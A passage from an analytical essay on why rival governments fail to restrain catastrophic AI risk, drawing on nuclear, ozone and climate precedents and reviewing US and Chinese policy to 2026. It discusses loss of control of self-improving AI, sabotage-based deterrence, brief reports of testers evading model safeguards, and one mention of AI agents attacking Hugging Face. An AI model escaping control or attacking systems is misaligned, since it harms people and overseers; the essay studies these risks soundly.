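| Above 9 points | Presses on, and would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement | A cheaper form of restraint, or a reward for joining |

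Only a cost between eight and nine points produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by pressing on, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had stopped. Sunstein argues that the United States did not face this dilemma with either environmental treaty. Its position on CFCs matches the first row, and its position on Kyoto matches the last. Realists who stress inspection are assuming the second row. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will put AI in the last row, where better inspection alone would achieve nothing.

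### What international AI bodies change

Governments have created several international bodies on AI since 2023. A network of AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, first met in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members, but without China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. If they agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability, governments could base a treaty on that measure. But a country loses nothing by ignoring their results, and the network has no way to verify what China is doing.

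In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. Its closest precedent is the ozone assessment of 1986, which helped persuade governments that restraint was worth the cost. The panel could do the same for AI if leaders trusted it. But the United States, whose estimate of the danger matters most, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it may be hard to persuade.

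The summits have changed incentives least. The United States and China both signed the 2023 declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Refusing had few consequences for them, and signing would have required little of them. The 1992 climate convention had the same weakness. As Barrett observes, almost every country joined it and compliance was perfect, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

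GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an opinion article by the head of a security policy centre in Geneva, calls the international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive". It argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, citing ozone and climate among the precedents. But the United States took part in climate negotiations in 1992 and still rejected Kyoto's binding limits in 2001. The article supports a global compact on extreme AI risk, with common definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. Common definitions would make violations easier to recognize, but the compact would also need to give states a reason to accept safeguards that slow them down.

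Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that produced CFCs could escape the treaty's trade ban by joining. The same approach could make access to advanced chips depend on accepting safety rules. Under current American export controls, China cannot get the best chips by agreeing to limit dangerous development. Offering it that option would give it something to gain from restraint, although Washington would have to trust the rules enough to supply its main rival.

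Barrett warns that harsher trade penalties are less credible, and that countries may retaliate if they think the agreement is unfair. Penalties work better when an injured state can impose them alone. In 2003, for example, the European Union threatened tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit because the United States had imposed illegal tariffs on steel. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

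Two powers could not easily enforce an agreement on AI by each threatening to resume its own development if the other violated it. A retaliatory tariff on oranges mainly hurts the country that grows them, whereas a renewed race to superintelligence would endanger both sides, so each might doubt that the other would really retaliate. The penalty would therefore have to be something else, such as cutting off chips or trade.

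For climate change, Barrett recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, so that the hardest part doesn't hold up the rest. Kyoto put HFCs and carbon dioxide under a single limit, and governments made much more progress on HFCs once they dealt with them separately in Kigali. On AI, governments could start by reporting serious incidents to one another or protecting the most capable models from theft, since each government would benefit even if others did little. Neither measure would slow any country's AI development, so agreement on them would be weak evidence that the same governments would accept a limit on building superintelligence.

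## Explanations from timing and deferred danger

A government can neglect a danger to humanity even if it trusts its rivals and would gain from a treaty. The danger may be so new that experts disagree about it, or it may seem unlikely to arrive until everyone now in office has retired. Two published accounts keep Sears's idea of macrosecuritization failure but put causes like these ahead of great-power rivalry, so they compete with P3.

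*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, argues that states came to depend on the atomic bomb before they agreed on how dangerous it was. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, scholars at MGIMO University in Moscow, argue that a world of sovereign states presupposes an endless future, so officials struggle to act on a warning that humanity's time may run out.

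### Too early to agree, too late to undo

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that any new technology creates. At first, governments could change course easily, but nobody knows what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is hard. For example, leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors soon warned about it, but the industry disputed the evidence. When the American government began to restrict it in the 1970s, refineries and car engines relied on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

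The lock-in article finds the same dilemma in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1945 and 1946 many scientists and politicians wanted international control, and some wanted a world government. Others doubted that the bomb threatened all humanity or required extraordinary measures. A minister could believe that atomic war would be horrible and still think ordinary diplomacy was enough to prevent it.

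At the end of 1946 the United States had nine atomic bombs. Public alarm grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash. By the end of 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads, and NATO's plans for defending Western Europe depended on them. Giving up the warheads would have meant paying for much larger armies and persuading West Germany that its allies could still protect it.

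These dates are consistent with the dilemma, but they do not distinguish its effects from those of rivalry. The expensive arrangements built around the bomb were mostly defences against the Soviet Union. If the two sides had been friends, NATO would have had little reason to build them and would have lost little by dismantling them.

South Africa is a rough test of this. It built six atomic bombs and took them apart around 1990. President F. W. de Klerk later said the threat had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The case also fits the lock-in account, since the programme was small and secret and few people depended on it. De Klerk's government may also have been reluctant to leave the bombs to a black majority government.

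### Small risks that add up

The lock-in article also tries to explain why states keep nuclear weapons even though nearly everyone now knows the danger. Many people believe these weapons make major wars rarer but would make one far worse if it broke out. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener coined the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of such rare but extreme disasters.

Rendall (2022) makes this argument in detail in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. If the risk is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three assumed values of *p*.

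| Period | 1% every year | 0.1% every year | 1% at first, then falling by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 20 years | 18% | 2% | 5% |
| 70 years | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 200 years | 87% | 18% | 5% |

The last column shows that disaster is not inevitable if the risk keeps falling. *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) draws this possibility from the political scientist Joseph Nye. (The paper gives the yearly fall in risk as 80 per cent, but its total of 5 per cent requires a fall of 20 per cent.) Uchaev and Kvartalnov think it implausible that the risk is either constant or steadily falling, because the danger has risen and fallen in waves, with peaks in 1962, 1983 and 2022.

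At 1 per cent a year, a president with a four-year term has a 96 per cent chance of handing the problem to a successor. Each successor faces the same odds, not the 50 per cent risk, and so has the same reason to leave things alone.

The benefits of avoiding other wars add up along with the risks, so adding up the risks does not by itself make the gamble a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterrence gives the people alive in each four-year term a benefit of 5 units, and that a nuclear war would do them 100 units of harm. If the chance of war is 4% per term, their expected loss is 4 units, and the gamble is worthwhile for them in every term. But if the war would also do 900 units of harm to later generations, the full expected loss is 40 units, eight times the benefit. Each government would then accept a gamble that is unacceptable overall, because it leaves out most of the damage.

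Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, meaning that those who have it benefit now while most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Rendall draws the moral conclusion in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that relying on deterrence is foolish if it does not keep the peace, and that the living are exploiting their descendants if it does.

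### What the surveys suggest

The surveys Rendall collects suggest that people are not making this bet knowingly, since they would then expect a nuclear war only after their own deaths. In 2018, Americans put the chance of a nuclear attack affecting them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. In three surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least 75 per cent of Russians said that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

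Few Americans seem to treat nuclear war as an urgent problem. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, far more of them named inflation as the country's most serious problem than named anything else. In the 1980s, researchers asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important problem. The most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. In a study at the University of New Hampshire that decade, 44 per cent of students thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. Over half were involved in social or political causes, but only 12 per cent were involved in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race.

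This looks more like procrastination than cold calculation. Rendall adds that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can picture it, and few people alive today remember Hiroshima. People also respond weakly to scale. In one experiment, they judged a war with eight times the death toll of another to be only twice its size.

Poll answers are weak evidence, though. Rendall mentions a survey in which 39 per cent of Europeans agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80 per cent said the prospect frightened them. Some people may feel the fear only when asked about it.

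The surveys also measure the views of the public rather than those of the leaders who make the decisions. Short terms in office might explain why elected leaders delay, but Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years, and its arsenal grew throughout. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war over that time was about 17 per cent, roughly four times the chance in one presidential term.

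Rivalry helps to explain why people put the problem off, because some of the apparent procrastination is distrust of other countries. Americans and Russians tend to think that disarmament by all nuclear powers would be desirable but isn't feasible, and Rendall thinks a key reason is that they see other countries as the obstacle. Since at least the late 1990s, Russians have seen the United States as the main source of nuclear danger. Americans who perceive a greater threat of attack are keener to keep nuclear weapons.

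### A world of states that expects to last for ever

Uchaev and Kvartalnov look for the cause in how governments imagine the future. Medieval Christians expected the world to end, which helped justify empires that claimed authority over everyone. Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the modern state developed with a different idea, that states would compete indefinitely and history would not end. Absolutist France and early modern England banned prophecies of the apocalypse. In this account, states can justify acting separately only as long as people do not think they share a fate.

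A weapon that could end civilization contradicts that idea, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov predict two reactions. People who take the danger seriously will want to limit the sovereignty of states. States that keep their sovereignty will "eternalize" the danger, which means reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. One way is to deny that nuclear war would be catastrophic, as the American strategist Herman Kahn did. Another is to promise a technical escape, as Reagan did with his missile shield.

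Uchaev and Kvartalnov's main evidence from the 1940s is the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which described the bomb as an unprecedented means of destruction and proposed an international authority that would have taken over part of each state's sovereignty. They acknowledge that the passages they quote do not mention extinction. They draw a clearer contrast between later campaigners. The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 warned of the end of the human race and called for limits on sovereignty. The campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons stressed suffering and the law, and the treaty barely limits sovereignty.

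In their 2024 article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude that officials also eternalized the danger in the climate debates of 1987 to 1992. The public record fits this. In 1988 a conference in Toronto warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war". In March 1989, 24 countries signed a declaration at The Hague calling for a United Nations authority that could sometimes act without unanimous agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not sign. The 1992 climate convention reaffirmed state sovereignty and referred to letting economic development continue "in a sustainable manner".

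The two predictions are hard to test because they cover almost any reaction. A government confirms the first if it gives up some sovereignty and can usually be said to confirm the second if it refuses. Reagan dreaded nuclear war, so by the first prediction he should have wanted to limit sovereignty. He wanted a missile shield instead, which Uchaev and Kvartalnov count as eternalizing. The INF Treaty is a better test because it fits neither prediction well. Reagan and Gorbachev took the danger seriously and destroyed a whole class of missiles without giving up much sovereignty.

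The theory's link between separate states and an endless future may also be particular to European history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov note that imperial China, ancient Egypt and pre-Christian Rome combined universal empire with a view of time as endless. The link is therefore a doubtful guide to what Chinese leaders will do.

### Would the failures have happened without rivalry?

Deferred danger probably cannot explain the history of the atomic bomb without rivalry. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, and deterrence is useful only against an adversary. Rivalry explains why governments wanted the weapons, and deferred danger helps explain why they tolerate the risk of keeping them.

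Some realists say that the nuclear problem can't be solved. Rendall replies that a world government strong enough to enforce disarmament could solve it, and that states don't create one because they value other things more, such as sovereignty. If states put security first, as most realists believe, it is puzzling that they accept an arrangement likely to end in disaster. Deferral explains this if governments care about security mainly in the near future. But no single state can create a world government, so a realist could answer that each state is doing the best it can alone.

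The end of the Cold War should have been the best chance to test the two explanations, because rivalry was low. Rendall thinks the West missed an opportunity for radical change because it cared less about building a lasting peace than it had about winning. That supports the deferral account. Yet in its 1994 review of its nuclear forces, the American government kept a large arsenal partly as a hedge in case reform failed in Russia, which suggests that fear of a future rival can preserve weapons after the present rivalry has ended.

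Cases without a rival show more clearly that delay alone can lead governments to neglect a danger. Before COVID-19, experts had warned for years that governments were unprepared for a pandemic. A country could have stored masks and planned for overcrowded hospitals without any other country's consent, but many did too little. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, points out that Western states put terrorism high on their security agendas in the early 2000s, although climate change is the more fundamental threat to life. Terrorists were not a rival great power, so the contrast does not support P3 directly. But they could have drawn this attention either because they were human enemies or because they had just carried out a shocking attack.

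Governments do sometimes act on very rare dangers. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it had done so by about 2011. The search was cheap and threatened nobody's interests. A danger's rarity seems to discourage governments most when the remedy is expensive.

The leader from the earlier examples shows how deferral and rivalry combine. She considers holding back as bad as adding three percentage points of risk, but it lowers the risk by eight points if the rival is sure to hold back too, so she does it. Now suppose the danger is spread evenly over twenty years and she counts only the four years of her own term. Holding back then lowers the risk she cares about by only 1.6 points, so she presses on even though she trusts the rival completely.

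Without a rival, her restraint would lower the total risk by nine points, from ten per cent to one, but only 1.8 of those points would fall within her term. That is still less than the three-point loss from holding back. But much of that loss is her position against the rival, so without one it might fall below 1.8 points, and she would then hold back. Both rivalry and deferral therefore discourage restraint, because rivalry increases what she gives up and deferral reduces the benefit she sees.

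For climate change, then, these explanations can largely replace the one based on rivalry, since countries want cheap energy whether or not they have enemies, while for nuclear weapons they supplement it.

### Whether the danger from AI is deferred

The lock-in article applies its argument to climate engineering and, more cautiously, to AI. Governments might cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, which would let them go on burning fossil fuels. If a war or a pandemic then interrupted the spraying, temperatures could soar. As with deterrence, governments would have exchanged a serious continuing problem for a rarer and much worse one.

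Adding up yearly risks may not suit AI. Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as we stay in a dangerous situation, from "transition risks", which we face while moving from one situation to another. Adding up yearly risks suits state risks, but many people consider superintelligence a transition risk, because they expect the danger to pass once researchers can make such a system reliably do what people intend. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung doubt that there will be one moment of success, and a solution that works at first might later fail. The risk could then be fairly low in any one period but high over a long time.

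Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top one. A company with no competitors might still be tempted to climb one more rung. Competition makes stopping harder, because a company that stops gives up the money while the others may still set off the explosion.

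The Collingridge dilemma applies to AI more directly. Amodei's doubt that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers much illustrates the first half. The second half gets worse as companies and armed forces come to depend on AI.

However, a leader who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence within the decade would not see the danger as deferred, and the two explanations predict different responses from such leaders. If the main obstacle is that the danger seems distant, they should be more willing to accept restraint than leaders who expect superintelligence later. If the main obstacle is rivalry, they should be more eager to race to build it before the other side does, as Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do.

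## Whether a national security framing can serve safety

A leader who expects superintelligence within the decade and cares only about her own country may want to build it before her rival does. But she also has a selfish reason for caution, since a loss of control could kill her citizens too. If that reason often prevails, the two framings compete less than P2 implies and, contrary to P4, the danger need not remain if the national security framing wins.

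In a passage quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), Sears himself reasons that a threat to human existence also threatens every nation, because no state can outlive humanity. He took the failure of states to remove such threats as evidence against realism, which holds that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that this does not follow, because a state may think that removing a threat to humanity would leave the state itself exposed to a more likely threat. This is one of the few published objections to Sears by name, though it addresses his argument against realism.

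In one example, the United States is about to be able to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that wants only to survive will then build the system, despite a 10 per cent chance of destroying everybody. The choice reverses if the chance that China goes ahead falls below 10 per cent. Even a purely selfish government could therefore hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would do the same.

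### Why a race might defeat the racer

Earlier in 2024 Futerman had warned people in AI safety against the national security framing, but he then wrote a paper with Corin Katzke that bases its case for restraint almost entirely on national security. Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions that make a race attractive: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about surviving. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, a country that races endangers itself.

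One danger, which Futerman had already warned of in his reply to Aschenbrenner, is a war in which a nuclear power attacks a rival's project before it is finished. The racing state would be safe from attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing against it. It could try to hide the project, but rivals would probably notice such large data centres. They might also refrain from attacking because they expected to win themselves, but such a close race would leave no time for safety. Spying does not solve the problem, because the lead disappears if rivals can steal the results, and they have more reason to use force if they can't.

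The next danger is loss of control, since an AI system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if nobody could direct it. A decisive lead probably requires very fast progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. That speed would leave researchers less time to learn how to control each new system.

Even if the United States won the race and kept its AI system under control, the victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably use it to defeat their opponents at home too.

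Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspection could therefore be far from perfect and still give each government enough confidence to hold back.

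But a supporter of racing would dispute the value of 2 for racing alone. Someone who expects the United States to avoid war, keep control of the system and use its dominance well might put it at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue only that a loss of control is more likely if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. They take no position on how likely it is, so their case depends on how large the reader thinks the dangers are.

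The argument still counts against P2, and it does not rule out ordinary competition. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat AI as a matter of national security. It names uncontrolled AI systems as a threat to the nation, alongside terrorists and rival states such as China.

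Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is modeled on nuclear deterrence. A state that seeks dominance through AI endangers its rivals, because it may lose control of the system and harm everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. They think the great powers are already close to this position, and that it could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

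They also want to keep any sabotage from leading to war. Each side would say in advance how it might respond to a dangerous project, and would disclose enough about its data centres to show which ones serve only ordinary customers. They do not expect the standoff to last decades. They hope fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspection, which would make later cooperation easier.

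If this works, it is a counterexample to P4, because the danger decreases even though each government fears only for itself. Sears might reply that the danger would only be suspended, as it is with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation may have helped prevent a nuclear war, but the weapons still exist.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that threats of sabotage would work so smoothly. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they might take that risk if they could see that the rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American government risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. The threat of sabotage could therefore fail to deter a project in its early years and later lead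 to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how a national security framing could make a loss of control more likely. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by communism as worse than the risk of nuclear war. Similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

They contrast this with the caution of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist. When scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Compton was working on the most urgent national security project of his time, so the framing does not always make people reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues date his limit to after Germany's defeat, but Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying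 it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he might have kept to the limit even with Germany undefeated. But calculations put the actual risk below his limit, so he never had to give up the bomb to respect it, whereas a leader who applied the same limit to superintelligence might have to give up a great deal.

### Working with security officials

Some people who want governments to take AI risk seriously favour the national security framing for practical reasons. In the summer of 2024, a commenter on Futerman's summary of Sears wrote that political opposition to sensible measures was very strong in the United States. The commenter argued that people worried about AI should try to persuade national security officials, because Republican politicians who distrusted talk of AI safety might listen to those officials. The commenter expected this to lead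 more or less inevitably to a government project to build superintelligence, but was not necessarily asking for one.

Another reader saw national security as the most likely route to success, though Futerman's article had made them less sure. This reader thought the dispute with Aschenbrenner depended partly on how long it would take to make superintelligence controllable. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of an American lead for safety work and thought researchers might solve the problem in months. If the work took ten years, a two-year lead would not be enough.

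Futerman replied that national security framings had a very poor record, so doubts about the humanity framing were no reason to adopt them. As a fallback he preferred ordinary politics, in which governments can require safety tests, improve computer security and limit the spread of dangerous models without declaring an emergency. He also feared that a national security framing would lead officials to make decisions in secret, where they could ignore the scientists most concerned about safety, as they had done with the atomic bomb. Scientists who do have access to officials can also give bad advice. Futerman pointed out that Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's advocate, later helped convince American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over Reagan's missile shield.

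Appeals to national security helped bring about restraint on biological weapons and missile defences, so the record is more mixed than Futerman suggests. But the superpowers lost little by giving these up, so their restraint is weak evidence that similar arguments would persuade a government to give up a technology it expected to make it dominant.

Leicht thinks that predicting a takeover of AI by security agencies helps bring it about. He points out that safety advocates have a motive to predict it, because Republicans who would refuse to regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic technology safer. The leading AI companies also have a motive, because established defence contractors are much harder for new competitors to displace than ordinary software companies.

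Adopting a national security framing may work against safety advocates. Leicht warns that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they lack classified information, and can keep decisions from voters by citing national security. Advocates who had won over the agencies might then be unable to find out whether anyone was following their advice. Competition could also become more reckless if it moved from companies to armed forces.

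Leicht argued in March 2025 that the takeover was far from inevitable. Defence contracts for AI were small, and private investors were already paying for rapid progress. When President Trump presented a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. This supports Leicht's advice not to treat the change as settled, but it also suggests that two years of predictions had not yet influenced the American government much. Leicht accepts that some gain in AI capabilities would make government intervention nearly unavoidable, so part of the disagreement is about when that will happen.

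### Safety standards during an arms race

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is lowering safety standards and making the United States itself less secure. They are researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

They compare AI with nuclear technology in the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risks, and that the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

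Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now want to do both, and that the companies use the supposed race to justify speed. In their view, the companies have also changed what safety means. Military and industrial safety standards limit how often a particular system may fail at a particular job. On one common scale, equipment in the strictest class may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead test what a model can do in general, which gives little evidence of whether it will work reliably in, for example, a system that helps soldiers choose targets.

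A government that fears China and lowers its standards to adopt AI quickly may become easier for China to attack. If its armed forces use models closely related to commercial ones, an enemy may be able to exploit weaknesses that originate in the commercial versions. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

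Starr's career partly counts against this argument, because he developed his strict methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry evidently does not have to lower every safety standard. But his limit applied to power stations, and a less safe power station would have given the United States no advantage in a war. Officials may find it much harder to insist on caution when they think the risky product is also the one they need to beat the rival.

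Khlaaf and Myers West are also awkward allies for anyone worried about superintelligence, because they regard warnings of "existential" risk as speculative and complain that AI companies use those warnings, along with the race, to escape normal safety rules. Their argument is about unreliable systems that armed forces might adopt now. It gives a reason to distrust talk of an AI race, but it does not measure how far such talk has lowered safety standards.

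### Dangers that suit the framing

People who disagree about the national security framing are often thinking of different dangers, and it suits some of them much better than others.

| Danger | What a national security framing contributes | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals an advanced model | A known enemy, and agencies with experience of guarding secrets | Good |
| Terrorists misuse AI | An enemy that all the great powers fear | Good |
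| People lose control of an AI system | Money and authority, but also a reason to accept the risk | Partial |
| Governments cut corners because they are racing | A reason to race harder | Poor |

Theft is the simplest case, since preventing it protects both the nation and humanity. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets its abilities without paying for the research, and may be less careful with it than the company that built it. But Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme secrecy could drive away talented researchers, and that putting the whole project in one place would make it easier to destroy.

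Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could make terrorist groups with limited expertise far more dangerous. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of this kind that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The great powers could cooperate against this danger while remaining rivals, as they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. P2 is weakest here, because even a government that thinks only of its own citizens has good reason to help other governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

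Loss of control is harder to classify because it could happen in several ways. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one person could deliberately release a dangerous system. That would look much like terrorism, and security agencies would know how to treat it.

People could also lose control gradually, by letting AI make more and more decisions until they can't manage without it. A national security framing could make this worse. Armed forces that are slow to rely on AI will expect to lose to rivals that adopt it faster, so each has a reason to hand over more decisions.

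The hardest case is AI that does AI research by itself, with each generation building a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control if a state ran this process at full speed, but they also see why a state might try it to overtake a rival. Security officials could insist on strict supervision, or approve the project for fear that the rival was doing the same. An American official who watched only for foreign threats would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they belonged to an American company.

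Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so even selfish states also have reason to share research on making AI do what people intend. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing a method would be less attractive if it also made AI more capable, because it would help a rival catch up.

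A national security framing fits the danger of racing worst, because a state's own policy helps cause that danger. Officials who see only the rival as the threat will tend to respond to each of its advances by speeding up their own development. Hendrycks and colleagues try to correct this by making a bid for dominance dangerous to the state that attempts it, while Katzke and Futerman try to show leaders that such a bid is already dangerous to that state.

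### How fear of a rival changes the choice

A simple calculation shows how the framing can change a government's choice even when the technology stays the same. The numbers are invented and separate from those used for the leader in earlier sections.

Suppose that a catastrophe costs 100 points and a rival's victory costs *R*. If the government races, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and if there is no catastrophe the rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If the government takes more care, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent, but the rival's chance of winning otherwise rises to 60 per cent. The expected costs are:

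- racing: 15 + (0.85 × 0.20)*R* = 15 + 0.17*R*
- care: 5 + (0.95 × 0.60)*R* = 5 + 0.57*R*

Racing costs less once 0.40*R* is greater than 10, which means once *R* is above 25.

| Cost of the rival's victory (*R*) | Expected cost of racing | Expected cost of care | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 | 10.7 | Care |
| 25 | 19.25 | 19.25 | Equal |
| 50 | 23.5 | 33.5 | Racing |
| 100 | 32 | 62 | Racing |

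A framing that presents the rival as a mortal enemy raises *R*. A leader who puts *R* at 10 proceeds cautiously. If her advisers persuade her that it is 50, she races and triples the risk of catastrophe, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. At 100, much like the people who said "Better dead than Red", she considers the rival's victory as bad as the catastrophe.

The table changes one assumption at a time, but a national security framing can also change her view of the other numbers, as its defenders hope it will.

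| Change to the example | Racing costs less once *R* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Officials come to think that racing carries a 35% chance of catastrophe | 68 |
| Better protection against theft halves the rival's chance of winning in both cases | 50 |
| Racing also brings a risk of war with an expected cost of 6 points | 40 |
| If the rival wins, its own system has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe | 12 |

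Better protection against theft makes caution more attractive because the government can slow down without giving its work away. Fear of war also encourages caution, as Katzke and Futerman would expect.

The original example left out the danger from the rival's own system, and including it makes racing more attractive. If that system has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, racing is no worse than taking care, even when *R* is zero. Above 25 per cent, a leader who wanted only to protect humanity, and did not mind which country won, would choose to race. The humanity framing can therefore also lead to a race if each side believes its own engineers are more careful. But racing might also make the rival hurry and take less care, which would weaken this reason to race.

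The model also treats the rival's response as fixed. If the rival slowed down when it saw the other government taking precautions, its chance of winning might stay well below 60 per cent. The model allows no agreement between the two governments and omits what victory might do to democracy at home.

People who want to use the national security framing for safety would need to make officials worry more about theft, war and loss of control without making them much more afraid that the rival will win. This is difficult because people usually explain why a model needs protection from theft by describing what the rival would do with it.

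## What rival governments have done about catastrophic AI risk

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had taken enough steps on AI to test P4 and P5 against their conduct. Three questions help to grade each step. Did officials pay attention to the risks of AI? Was the risk catastrophic, meaning that it could kill very many people or end human control of AI, and not just a rival's progress or unwelcome speech? Did the state accept any restraint on itself? The last question matters most for P4, because a government can study a danger for years while adding to it.

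### American testing and the White House accord

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the US Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Claude for dangerous skills in biology and cyberattacks, among other things. In most cases the American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the institute published this finding, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

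President Biden's 2023 order had also required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their largest models. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order, but the testing continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to concentrate on foreign AI and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so catastrophic misuse remained on the agenda.

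The center's work on Chinese models shows that research funded on national security grounds can be useful to anyone worried about misuse, whatever their nationality. In September 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The commerce secretary, however, presented the result as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, and the report required nothing of American companies.

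On 26 September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, and that a country in the lead should not "open it up". The lead he described would be larger than the one Amodei claims, and large enough to use a few months of it for safety. His position supports Futerman's doubt that a racing state would ever use its lead to slow down.

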